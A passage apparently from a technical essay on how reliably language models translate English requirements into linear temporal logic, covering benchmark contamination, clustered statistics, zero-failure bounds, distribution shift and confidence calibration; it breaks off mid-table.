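In the Warehouse column, end-to-end accuracy (46.2%) is far above the share of complete dictionaries (13.0%). One would expect it to be no higher, because a formula with a wrong variable is wrong. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The example dictionaries in the prompts also record the English wording of each phrase, so some dictionaries may have been marked wrong even though they would have produced the right formula.

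Grounding has since improved greatly. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to choose the action first and then its objects from the scenario's list. End-to-end accuracy rose to 95.0% in the warehouse, 93.4% in search and rescue and 98.3% for traffic lights. But the method was tested only on VLTL-Bench, so these scores depend on the same 43 templates.

The 100% for lifted translation is less informative than it seems, because the T5 model had very probably seen the test sentences and their formulas in training. English and colleagues divide their items into training and test data but describe no step that keeps all the items from one template on the same side. The program picks templates at random and makes around 170 items per template in each scenario, so both sides almost certainly contain every template. Lifting replaces phrases with placeholders, which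 removes most of what distinguished the items. Two items from one template become nearly or exactly the same sentence, so a lookup table with 43 rows would do about as well as the model.

### How many independent tests?

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, when they interviewed several people from each household. Their correction, the design effect, is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

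$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of sentences per template, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if two sentences from the same template are no more likely to share a result than any other two, and 1 if the translator always gets all of a template's sentences right or all of them wrong. Dividing the total number of sentences by the design effect gives the number of independent sentences that would measure accuracy equally well.

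Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that also come from templates. For the small mathematics model tested, $\rho$ was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time.

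Grouping doesn't always reduce precision this much. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks from 12 software projects, and two tasks from one project have much less in common than two copies of a template. A typical $\rho$ there was 0.034, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Items made from $K$ templates are equivalent to at most $K/\rho$ independent sentences, however many items the program makes. With 43 templates and Qiu's $\rho$ of 0.74, the limit is 58. Qiu warns that $\rho$ is specific to a model and benchmark, so 58 is only an illustration. For lifted translation, the true number is probably closer to 43, because two lifted items from the same template are almost identical.

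Suppose the 43 templates were a random sample of the patterns people use, and a translator got all of them right. The largest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 6.7%, the value of $e$ for which $(1-e)^{43} = 0.05$. English and colleagues say their evaluations used fewer than 1,000 examples. Counting 1,000 correct sentences as 1,000 independent tests would give an upper bound of 0.3%, more than twenty times lower.

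Even the 6.7% bound is optimistic. It requires a random sample of templates, but most of these began as hard cases that experts thought up. It also requires a translator that has not trained on the templates. If the researchers had kept ten templates out of training and the model had translated all ten correctly, the upper bound on error for new templates would have been 26%.

When some translations fail, cluster-robust standard errors deal with the grouping. For right-or-wrong scores, the formula that Miller gives simplifies to

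$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} \big(k_c - m_c\,\hat p\big)^2},$$

where $m_c$ is the number of sentences from template $c$ and $k_c$ is the number of those that the translator gets right. Each bracket is the template's surplus or shortfall compared with the overall score. If sentences from one template succeed and fail independently, these differences stay small and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they succeed or fail together, the differences are large and the standard error grows.

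For example, a benchmark might have 20 sentences from each of 43 templates, and a translator might get every sentence right for 40 templates and every sentence wrong for the other three. Its score would be 93.0%, with an interval of plus or minus 1.7 points by the ordinary formula and 7.6 points by the clustered formula. The clustered interval extends above 100%, so the bell-curve approximation fails again. Wilson's method, applied to 40 correct templates out of 43, gives an interval of 81% to 98%.

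In Miller's data, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with 588 passages. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluation results, now does this calculation. The calculation doesn't help much when a test has few templates, because it estimates the variation between templates from those few. With ten templates, Qiu found that 95% intervals from a related method, resampling whole templates, contained the true score only 85% of the time. If every answer is right, the clustered standard error is zero, just as the ordinary one is.

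The relevant groups are less obvious for end-to-end scores. Two sentences from different templates may both mention the "glass for alcoholic beverage", and a translator that cannot match this phrase to wine_glass will fail on both. A proper analysis would have to account for shared objects as well as shared templates.

Bayat and colleagues avoided the repetition when they tested newer models on VLTL-Bench. They found 42 distinct formulas among the 43 templates, and the percentages they report correspond to whole numbers out of 42.

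| Model, without worked examples | Right out of 42 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29 | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28 | 66.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 26 | 61.9% |

The Wilson interval for GPT-5.5 is about 59% to 85%, so its error rate on such patterns could be anywhere from 15% to 41%. The table doesn't establish a ranking either. For two models tested on the same questions, Miller recommends looking at the questions where they differ. GPT-5.5 is five formulas ahead of Mistral Medium, and this lead would be the strongest evidence for GPT-5.5 if it got right everything that Mistral Medium did, plus five more. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of those five differences would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way one time in 16, or 6%, which is just above the usual 5% threshold.

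These scores are lower than the 88% to 92% that the older GPT-4.1-mini got on the full benchmark with the *nl2spec* prompt. The prompts and the template weights differ. A template with one proposition can be used in every draw, but a template with three needs a draw with at least three propositions, so simple templates may be overrepresented among the items.

Running a translator several times on each sentence makes the score more precise only up to a point. The variance of a score averaged over $R$ runs on each of $n$ independent sentences is

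$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{R}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation in difficulty from sentence to sentence and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variation between runs on the same sentence. More runs shrink only the second term. Ten runs on 42 sentences produce 420 results, but still only 42 sentences.

### Tests without a failure

The calculation for 43 templates works for any number of tests. A translator with error rate $e$ gets all of $n$ independent sentences right with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

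| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Independent correct translations needed, with no error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that a translator's error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sentences if it makes no errors, about 4,700 if it makes one, and about 6,300 if it makes two. To have a good chance of passing, the translator needs a true error rate well below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, it would get through 3,000 sentences without an error only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000, and the answer key would have to be just as accurate.

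In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that safety-critical software needs. A common target for critical aircraft systems is one failure per billion hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets this target requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

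Butler and Finelli also rejected writing several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates, because this is valid only if the versions fail independently, and checking that would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to using two translators. If each is wrong on 1% of sentences, both will be wrong on one in 10,000 only if their errors are independent, and a sentence with an unstated "always" could easily mislead both.

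Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Where Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing a target requires, Littlewood and Strigini considered what a record of success allows one to predict. They used Bayesian statistics, starting with a distribution of belief over possible failure rates and updating it on the record. For translation, one could start by treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ correct translations, the probability that the next $k$ are all correct is then

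$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}.$$

After 43 correct translations, a model has an even chance of translating the next 44 correctly. A perfect record of any length gives about an even chance of an equally long run without errors. A more optimistic starting belief gives a better forecast, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that the usual grounds for optimism, such as a good development process, are too weak to support extreme claims.

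Nobody needs a translator that fails only once in a billion sentences, and collecting 3,000 independent requirements with checked formulas would be expensive but possible. However, projects rarely use just one formula. If a project has 200 requirements and errors are independent, a 90% chance of translating all of them correctly requires an error rate of about 0.05%. Showing that a translator meets this rate would take about 5,700 correct translations in a row.

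### Answers the translator has already seen

A test sentence gives little information about new sentences if the translator has already been given its answer. Cosler and colleagues clearly document a small case. Their main result, 16 right out of 36, came from a prompt written before they collected the test sentences. The score rose to 21 with a second prompt, which contained four examples drawn at random from the test set. Those four examples stayed in the test set, and the first prompt had failed on three of them.

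If the model translated all four example sentences correctly, it got 17 of the other 32 right, compared with 15 under the first prompt. In that case, three of the five additional correct translations were for sentences whose answers were in the prompt, and the examples helped with only two others. If the model got any of the four wrong, the examples helped with more of the others. Cosler and colleagues disclosed the overlap and described the improvement as slight.

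Leakage into a model's original training data is much harder to detect, because nobody outside the company that trained the model can easily check. The 2023 *nl2spec* paper prints at least eight of its test sentences with their reference formulas, and those sentences are also the basis of most VLTL-Bench templates. Any training set built from later web text may contain them. Changing the propositions doesn't help if the model has memorized the pattern.

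A split between training and test data can leak even if it contains no duplicates. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic templates at random within each difficulty level, so no template was on both sides. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and nearly all the original questions on one side were also on the other. Splitting by original question instead left the main result unchanged but made one secondary result worse. The equivalent precaution for VLTL-Bench would be to keep all items derived from any one of the 43 pairs on the same side. The safest test uses requirements that people wrote after the model's training ended and never published.

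### Combining expert labels with automatic ones

Experts are slow and costly, so a test with thousands of independently written requirements will probably rely on automatic marking for most of them. If that marking is biased, using more requirements makes the estimated error rate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small set of expert labels to correct it.

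Let $Z$ be 1 if an expert finds a formula wrong and 0 if not, and let $g$ be the automatic judge's verdict on the same scale. Experts label $L$ randomly chosen formulas, and the judge marks those and $U$ others. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e = \lambda\,\bar g_U + \big(\bar Z_L - \lambda\,\bar g_L\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the two sets and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. Say the judge marks 12% of 10,000 unlabelled formulas as wrong. On 200 other formulas, it marks 11% as wrong and the experts mark 8%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 12% + (8% − 11%) = 9%. The judge's bias cancels on average, because it affects both of the judge's terms equally. With $\lambda = 0$, only the experts count.

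The gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. When there are many unlabelled formulas, the best choice of $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the experts-only estimate by $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. It matched their preferences 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. With that correlation, 200 expert labels plus the judge's verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 207 expert labels alone.

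The best judge in Aruta and colleagues' tests of translated formulas had a kappa of 0.59. If the correlation were about the same, 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts would give roughly the precision of 300 labels alone, which is a useful but modest gain.

The labelled formulas also have to be a random sample. If the experts label only the formulas that the judge flags, nobody will find the errors that it misses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume independent or otherwise fixed sampling. Items made from shared templates violate independence here, as they do in an ordinary score.

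A small set of labels cannot show that an error rate is very low. If experts check 200 independent formulas and find no error that the judge missed, then by the zero-failure rule such errors could still occur in 1.5% of all formulas, even if the judge has marked a million others.

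## How error changes when requirements differ from the benchmark

Premise 3 was that the new requirement resembles the benchmark's items and that the translator is unchanged. A distribution shift occurs when the requirements in use differ from those used to measure the error, and the term covers several kinds of change. Suppose a benchmark contains the sentence "When the guard door opens, the arm must stop until the operator resets it", and a translator translates it correctly. Each row below changes one thing.

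| What changes | New requirement | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The arm freezes the moment the guard door comes open, and nothing but an operator reset frees it." | G(open → (stop W reset)) |
| Logical structure | "Once the machine is in automatic mode, the arm must stop whenever the guard door opens, until the operator resets it." | G(auto → G(open → (stop W reset))) |
| Domain vocabulary | "When the light curtain trips, the manipulator must hold safe torque-off until someone acknowledges the fault." | G(LC_TRIP → (STO W ACK)) |
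| Convention | The original sentence, from a company where "until" promises that the reset will come | G(open → (stop U reset)) |
| Translator | The original sentence, after the provider has updated the model | G(open → (stop W reset)) |

(Safe torque-off is a state in which the motors receive no power.)

When requirements differ from the benchmark in wording, structure or vocabulary, an engineer can often notice the difference by reading them. When they follow a different convention, the author may intend a different formula for the same sentence, and an engineer can't detect that from the sentence alone.

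A small share of unfamiliar requirements can raise the overall error rate substantially. Suppose a share *q* of new requirements is unlike anything in the benchmark, and the benchmark's error rate *e* still holds for the rest. The overall error rate then lies between (1 − *q*)*e*, if the model translates every unfamiliar requirement correctly, and (1 − *q*)*e* + *q*, if it mistranslates all of them. With *e* = 5% and *q* = 10%, the range is 4.5% to 14.5%.

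### More complex formulas

VLTL-Bench builds its formulas from 43 templates, so their structure can vary little. Bayat and colleagues built NLTLBench, published in June 2026, to vary structure systematically. They used Spot to generate random formulas as trees, with propositions at the leaves and operators at the branching points. For each batch they chose the available operators, up to ten propositions and a range of tree sizes. They then discarded any formula that no trace satisfies, that every trace satisfies, or that is equivalent to an earlier one.

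This left 897 base formulas. For 578 of them, the researchers added an equivalent version with the negations moved inwards, so that "not F p" becomes "G not p", because the two versions produce different English. Each of the 1,475 formulas has one rule-based sentence and three paraphrases of it, which makes 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The largest formula has 80 nodes and the deepest has nine nested temporal operators, compared with 33 and six in VLTL-Bench.

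| Model | Correct without worked examples | Correct with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.69% | 68.98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.78% | 66.75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.03% | 59.44% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.31% | 53.53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.54% | 46.73% |

Even the best model got about one sentence in three wrong. The 95% interval for Opus 4.7 is about plus or minus 3 points if only the 897 base formulas are counted as independent tests. Without examples, Opus 4.7 scored only 1.4 points lower than on VLTL-Bench's 42 distinct formulas, but DeepSeek scored 22 points lower. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because the VLTL-Bench scores are imprecise, but these results give no reason to subtract a standard amount from every model's score.

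To find out which formulas were hard, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model. It relates the probability *p* of a correct translation to five measurements $z_1, \dots, z_5$, each rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_5 z_5.$$

If one measurement rises by a standard deviation and the other four stay fixed, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), change by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. Sentences with equivalent formulas tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers allowed for this before combining the coefficients of the five models.

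| Measurement | Coefficient (95% interval) | Factor for the odds | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| States plus transitions of the minimized Büchi automaton | −0.815 (−1.169 to −0.460) | 0.44 | 4 of 5 models |
| Nodes in the smallest equivalent formula in the benchmark | −0.438 (−0.512 to −0.363) | 0.65 | 5 of 5 |
| Nesting depth of temporal operators | −0.257 (−0.336 to −0.178) | 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
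| Length of the sentence | −0.090 (−0.168 to −0.012) | 0.91 | 1 of 5 |
| Nodes in the formula as written | −0.088 (−0.171 to −0.005) | 0.92 | 0 of 5 |

The two node counts differ when a formula contains redundant parts. The catalogue version of the guard-door formula, with its extra "not reset", has nine nodes, but the smallest equivalent has six. The regression suggests that how complex the meaning is matters more than how complex the notation is. For a model that succeeds 68% of the time, success would fall to about 48% if the automaton were one standard deviation larger, but only to about 66% if the sentence were one standard deviation longer.

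These measurements separate successes from failures fairly well. The AUROC, which is the chance that the regression assigns a higher risk to a random failure than to a random success, is between 0.77 and 0.86. But four of the five measurements require the correct formula, which nobody has when a new requirement arrives. Measuring the translator's output is a poor substitute because an error changes the measurements. For example, the correct guard-door formula has six nodes and a nesting depth of 2, but without its G it has five nodes and a depth of 1, so the faulty translation looks like the easier case.

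Sentence length is known before translation, and a long requirement is a reason for caution even though length has a small coefficient in the regression. The coefficient is small because the regression holds the formula's complexity fixed. Without that control, longer sentences had lower success rates, presumably because complicated formulas need more words.

Many randomly generated formulas do not resemble real requirements. For example, a random draw can produce (F a) ↔ (b U G c), which means that *a* eventually happens exactly when *b* holds until *c* becomes permanent, a rule that machines are unlikely to need. Such formulas probably make NLTLBench harder than an engineer's list of requirements. However, its sentences come from formulas and usually name every operator, including the "always" that engineers leave out, which makes them easier to translate. These two differences push the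 error rate in opposite directions, so the error rate of one third is neither an upper nor a lower limit for guard doors.

Schön and colleagues tested a trained translator on formulas whose operator structures were absent from its training data. The test set has 249 formulas about a robot and five coloured regions, each worded in eight ways. Trained on the original sentences alone, the translator got 44.1% right. In one training run, 96% of its errors had the wrong operator structure. Adding thousands of generated sentences, which made the training data more varied, raised accuracy to 66.3%, even though none of them had the structure of a test formula.

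A translator that can only combine fixed patterns cannot correctly translate a requirement whose structure those patterns can't produce. The pattern-based version of Sundarsingh and colleagues' translator covers 674 of the 678 reference formulas in their robot data. Its catalogue for that robot has no pattern that fits the guard-door requirement, G(open → (stop W reset)), so it would mistranslate that requirement whatever its benchmark score.

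New wording can raise error rates more than mildly new structure. On commands for a mine rover, the pattern-based translator made errors on 1.1% of those with new formulas and 0.7% of those with new combinations of familiar patterns, but on 4.6% of those that a language model had paraphrased. A fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had error rates of 5.4%, 6.4% and 16.4% on the same three tests.

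### Short sentences and unstated conventions

Wang and colleagues found that even simple requirements can be mistranslated, although the NLTLBench results might suggest they are safe. They gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and tested it on sentences from Chen and colleagues' data, in both LTL and STL, grouped by the number of propositions in the reference formula.

| Propositions in the reference formula | LTL error | STL error |
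|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 43.4% |
| 4 or more | 50.3% | 55.1% |

The largest formulas were the hardest in STL, but the smallest were the hardest in LTL. The average LTL error over the three groups is 55.2%, so a project with only short requirements would have an error rate about ten points higher, even if nothing else changed.

The result doesn't directly contradict the regression, because a formula with two propositions can still contain many nested operators. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that all the difficulty of a six-word instruction lies in choosing and arranging the operators, and the model made nearly all its errors in this group at that step. In longer sentences the errors spread out, and mistakes with connectives such as "and" and "or" rose from 7% to 25% of the total.

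One short instruction in the data is "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)". GPT-5.2 translated it as (F prop_1) → (G not prop_2), which rules out prop_2 even before prop_1 happens. Another reader might take it to mean G(prop_1 → G not prop_2), which forbids prop_2 only from then on. Short sentences like this can be ambiguous without a convention for reading them. The T5 model was trained on the same data, which probably explains much of the gap between its error of about 2% and GPT-5.2's 48%.

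Saha and colleagues isolated the effect of one convention, the interpretation of "first". An instruction in an existing data set tells a robot to go first to AP1 and then to AP2, and to stay there. A strict reading forbids the robot from visiting AP2 before AP1, while a looser reading allows it. The reference formulas consistently follow the looser reading, although Saha and colleagues argue that anyone who writes "first" probably intends the strict one. They compared translators before and after removing the sentences for which the two readings give different formulas. The results below are for a synthetic data set made from eight patterns.

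| Translator | All sentences | Without the disputed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AdaRule, which derives guidelines from training examples | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Prompting with five examples | 76.5% | 97.4% |
| NEUROSTAR | 75.8% | 100.0% |

The prompted models' error fell from 23.5% to 2.6% with the same models and prompt. The ranking also reversed, with AdaRule falling from first to last once the test no longer included the convention that its training examples could teach it. The percentages are consistent with a test of 95 sentences before the removal and 49 after it, so AdaRule's original three-sentence lead over NEUROSTAR means little. The later gap of nine sentences is harder to dismiss. At a company that uses "first" strictly, a model that had learned the benchmark's convention would make errors because of it.

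### New vocabulary

NLTLBench tests only lifted translation, but Bayat and colleagues made a grounded version for a wheeled robot in an area with coloured regions. They replaced the placeholders with statements such as "the robot is in the blue region", dropped formulas that the map makes impossible, and had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite each sentence as an instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 got 48.37% right on the grounded version, compared with 67.69% on the placeholder version.

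Some of this drop may come from the rewriting. An example in the rewriting prompt turns "If green is true, then yellow must always be true" into an instruction that a robot must always stay in the yellow region if it is in the green one. The original presumably stands for green → G yellow, which applies only if the robot starts in the green region. The new version sounds like a rule that applies whenever the robot is in the green region, so a model that adds an outer G would be marked wrong for a sensible reading.

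Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report a much lower figure in *NeuroNL2LTL*. Their corpus, VERIFY, has 218,871 requirements in thirteen domains, including aerospace, automotive systems and medical devices. Each requirement comes with definitions such as "p: lane departure detected", and the translator has to return a formula in p, q and so on. They use Spot to check whether each formula is equivalent to the reference, and count it as right if it is.

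| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL, trained on the corpus | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 14.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, five examples | 12.9% |
| Simpler neural translator, trained on the corpus | 11.2% |
| NL2TL | 6.8% |

NL2TL, Chen and colleagues' system, scored 100% on VLTL-Bench with lifted sentences. VERIFY requires a translator to pick the right letter from the definitions, and its formulas are often deeply nested. Quansah and Bonnah call the test a distribution shift for the earlier systems. They also describe NL2TL as a way of prompting GPT-4, which doesn't match the trained T5 model, so the 6.8% may belong to a different version of the system. The two scores therefore shouldn't be read as a fall from 100% to 6.8% for one unchanged translator.

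Shift can't explain all of the difficulty either. NeuroNL2LTL trained on about 180,000 pairs from the corpus and still got 72% of the test wrong. Its accuracy fell to 19.3% without the definitions, so the vocabulary matters. But in a sample of 100 of its well-formed but wrong formulas, 41% had misplaced operators and 28% had the wrong temporal operator. Only about a quarter had the wrong propositions or misread the definitions. The corpus may contain hard formulas, or its reference formulas may not always match the English. It seems to consist largely of generated requirements, since the paper mentions 15 million generated formulas.

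The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024. They most often failed by using propositions that did not match the definitions or by inventing new ones. Their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### Requirements from real documents

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026), Newcomb and Ochoa took fifteen requirements from seven published software specifications, some from industry and some from universities. They gave six models two worked examples and asked each to translate every requirement five times, in separate sessions. The models also had to choose their own propositions. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement's meaning.

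On average, about 75% of single attempts were correct. The best model, GPT-5.2, got 83% right. The models translated nine of the fifteen requirements correctly in at least 83% of attempts, and for twelve of the fifteen, every model succeeded at least once in five attempts. But they translated requirement 6 correctly in only 5 of 30 attempts, and four of the six models never got it right. They translated requirement 8 correctly in 8 of 30 attempts, and three models never got it right.

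Requirement 6 permits a manual override except under two special operating conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5-mini translated it as

G((a and not e and not h) → X p),

where *a* means that automatic mode selection is active, *e* and *h* are the two special conditions, and *p* means that the override is permitted. This formula says when the override must be available. It doesn't forbid the override during EMCON or HERO, because the "if" part is then false. A prohibition would need something like G((e or h) → not p). A verifier using the model's formula would pass a system that permits the override at exactly the wrong time. Across all the wrong formulas, the researchers recorded this kind of fault, where a formula can be true although the system violates the requirement, 23 times.

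Under Requirement 8, only the person who started a call can talk, and everyone else can only listen. Many translations covered only one half of this rule. Both requirements are short, and neither looks especially difficult. The researchers had rated each requirement's difficulty in advance, but the ratings predicted failure poorly. Single attempts succeeded 98% of the time on easy requirements, 64% on medium, 75% on hard and 66% on very hard.

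For a safety engineer, this pattern is more worrying than a 25% error rate spread evenly across requirements. Asking again often corrects an occasional slip, but it doesn't help much when most models misread the same sentence in the same way. The 75% is also imprecise. If the fifteen requirements were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 90%, but the researchers chose them for their variety and temporal content.

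GPT-5.2 made errors on 17% of these attempts and on 48% of the sentences from Chen and colleagues' data, so real requirements are not always harder than benchmark sentences. Part of the gap probably arises because the hand marking allowed different readings, while the automatic scoring allows only the benchmark's convention.

Legal text is much harder to translate. Saha and colleagues compared 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words, with 98 robot instructions averaging nine words. They produced four candidate formulas for each item, using two models at two settings. All four were equivalent for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. If each item has one intended formula, at least one candidate must be wrong whenever the four are not all equivalent, so the average error rate across candidates is at least a quarter of 75%, or about 19%, for the legal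 sections and about 3% for the robot instructions. The true rates could be far higher, because several candidates can be wrong at once, and four equivalent candidates can share a mistake.

After several rounds of revision, NEUROSTAR produced a usable formula for 106 of the laws. People then examined one violating trace per formula and agreed that the trace also breaks the law in 89 cases (84%). This check can reveal a formula that forbids something legal, but it can miss one that permits something illegal. The law on aggressive driving, for example, lists speeding, following too closely and several other offences. The system's vocabulary had no separate propositions for them, so the formula became G(not ego_aggressive_driving). The logic is hard to fault, but whoever defines the proposition has to supply all the content of the law.

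### A changed translator

A translator can change even if the requirements stay the same. On NLTLBench, adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's score by four points and GPT-5.4's by less than half a point. When Schön and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the tool added about 13,600 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of its own instructions to the prompt. An update to those instructions would change the translator without any action by the user, who might not notice.

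The smallest change they tested was moving from a laptop to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Depending on the model and test, only 84.2% to 98.8% of the formulas agreed between the two machines. Their fine-tuned language models always chose the most probable next token, but the machines add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Average accuracy changed by at most half a point, but an engineer who has checked the guard-door formula on one machine can still get a different one on the other.

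### Does the ranking survive?

At first, many users need to know which translator to choose rather than its exact error rate, and a benchmark could show this even if its scores are too high or too low. The most recent evidence comes from Schön and colleagues' three tests in November 2026, which include two large models from the second half of that year. The researchers also tested four translators that run locally, which they trained for each test.

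| Accuracy (%) | Robot instructions | Unseen structures | Mine rover, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 77.3 | 40.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74.6 | 43.4 | 74.9 |

The models rank in broadly the same order on every test. The two large models always do best, and Qwen2.5-1.5B always beats the two models below it. But Opus 5.5's error rate ranges from 2.8% to 26%, so its rank as the best of the six is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong. Models with similar scores also change order between tests. Llama3.2-3B beats Qwen2.5-0.5B on the robot instructions and loses to it on both other tests. Opus 5.5 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra three times, but the researchers ran each model only once,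 and on the mine rover the lead is about six commands out of 599.

NLTLBench and VLTL-Bench agree to a similar extent. Without worked examples, seven of the ten pairs among the five models Bayat and colleagues tested rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Each of the three reversals depends on only one or two of VLTL-Bench's 42 formulas, so they could easily be due to chance.

Translators can also differ more in accuracy outside a familiar benchmark's domain than on the benchmark itself. English and colleagues report that their grammar-forced translator improved end-to-end accuracy by 5.49% on average over earlier systems, and out-of-domain accuracy by 14.06%.

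Rankings are least reliable when one system has trained on the benchmark's conventions and the other has not. Removing the disputed sentences moved AdaRule from first place to last. Similarly, the trained T5 model's large lead over GPT-5.2 on Chen and colleagues' data is weak evidence that it would do better on requirements for a guard door. It is reasonable to choose between two prompted models based on a large gap in their scores, but measuring the chosen model's error rate requires testing it on the project's own requirements.

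## Whether a translator's confidence reveals its errors

Premise 4 was that the average error rate applies to the single case, which is reasonable only if nothing visible distinguishes that case from the others. A confidence score might distinguish it. The score is a number computed for each translation without knowing the right formula, and it should tend to be lower when the translation is wrong. If the score works, an engineer with a guard door can use it instead of the benchmark average. But a score can be good in two different ways, and one that is good in the first way may not be good in the second.

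### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if it matches frequency, so that of all translations rated 90% sure, about 90% are right. To check this, one sorts translations with known outcomes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right translations. A reliability diagram plots these two numbers against each other, and calibrated confidence falls on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from it:

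$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ translations fall in bin $b$.

A confidence score ranks translations well if it places wrong ones below right ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random wrong translation gets a lower score than a random right one, with a tie counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can rank well without being a probability.

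Suppose a translator gets 80 of 100 sentences right, and two scores rate its work.

| Score | Rating of the 80 right translations | Rating of the 20 wrong ones | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 98% | 20.4 points | 1 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every translation the same number, the benchmark accuracy, so it can't help identify which formulas are wrong. The overconfident score gives every right translation 99% and every wrong one 98%, which separates them perfectly. Anyone with enough labelled translations can correct its calibration by reading 99% as "right" and 98% as "wrong". No such relabelling can make the flat score distinguish right translations from wrong ones, so good ranking is harder to achieve than good calibration.

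### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes a formula one token at a time and computes a probability for each token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole formula. This requires no extra runs of the model, but it gives the probability of one string of symbols rather than of its meaning. Suppose a model gives 40% to G(open → (stop U reset)), 35% to G(open → (stop W reset)), and 25% to the catalogue version of the W formula, which includes a redundant "not reset". The most probable string uses U, although the two W formulas have the same meaning and a combined probability of 60%.

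In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) studied calibration in semantic parsing, the translation of English into programs. They tested popular text-generating models on four data sets and found that calibration varied with both the model and the data, so a good result for one translator on one benchmark is weak evidence about other translators or benchmarks.

Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. A user can instead ask the model how sure it is, but a model that misread "until" while translating may misread it again while checking. Asking a different model doesn't necessarily help. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), models from the Mistral and Phi families judged whether formulas in first-order logic, which has no temporal operators, matched their English sentences. They accepted 97.8% and 96.2% of the right translations, but rejected only 4.8% and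 10.5% of the wrong ones. Treated as a score with two values, these verdicts have AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) combines the two ideas by training a model to judge translations. A solver first determines which training examples are equivalent to their references. The trained model then takes only a problem and a candidate translation as input, and its next-token probability is the score.

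### Agreement among repeated translations

Another approach runs the translator several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counts how often the results have the same meaning. Five runs on the guard-door sentence might give these formulas:

| Run | Formula | Group |
|---|---|---|
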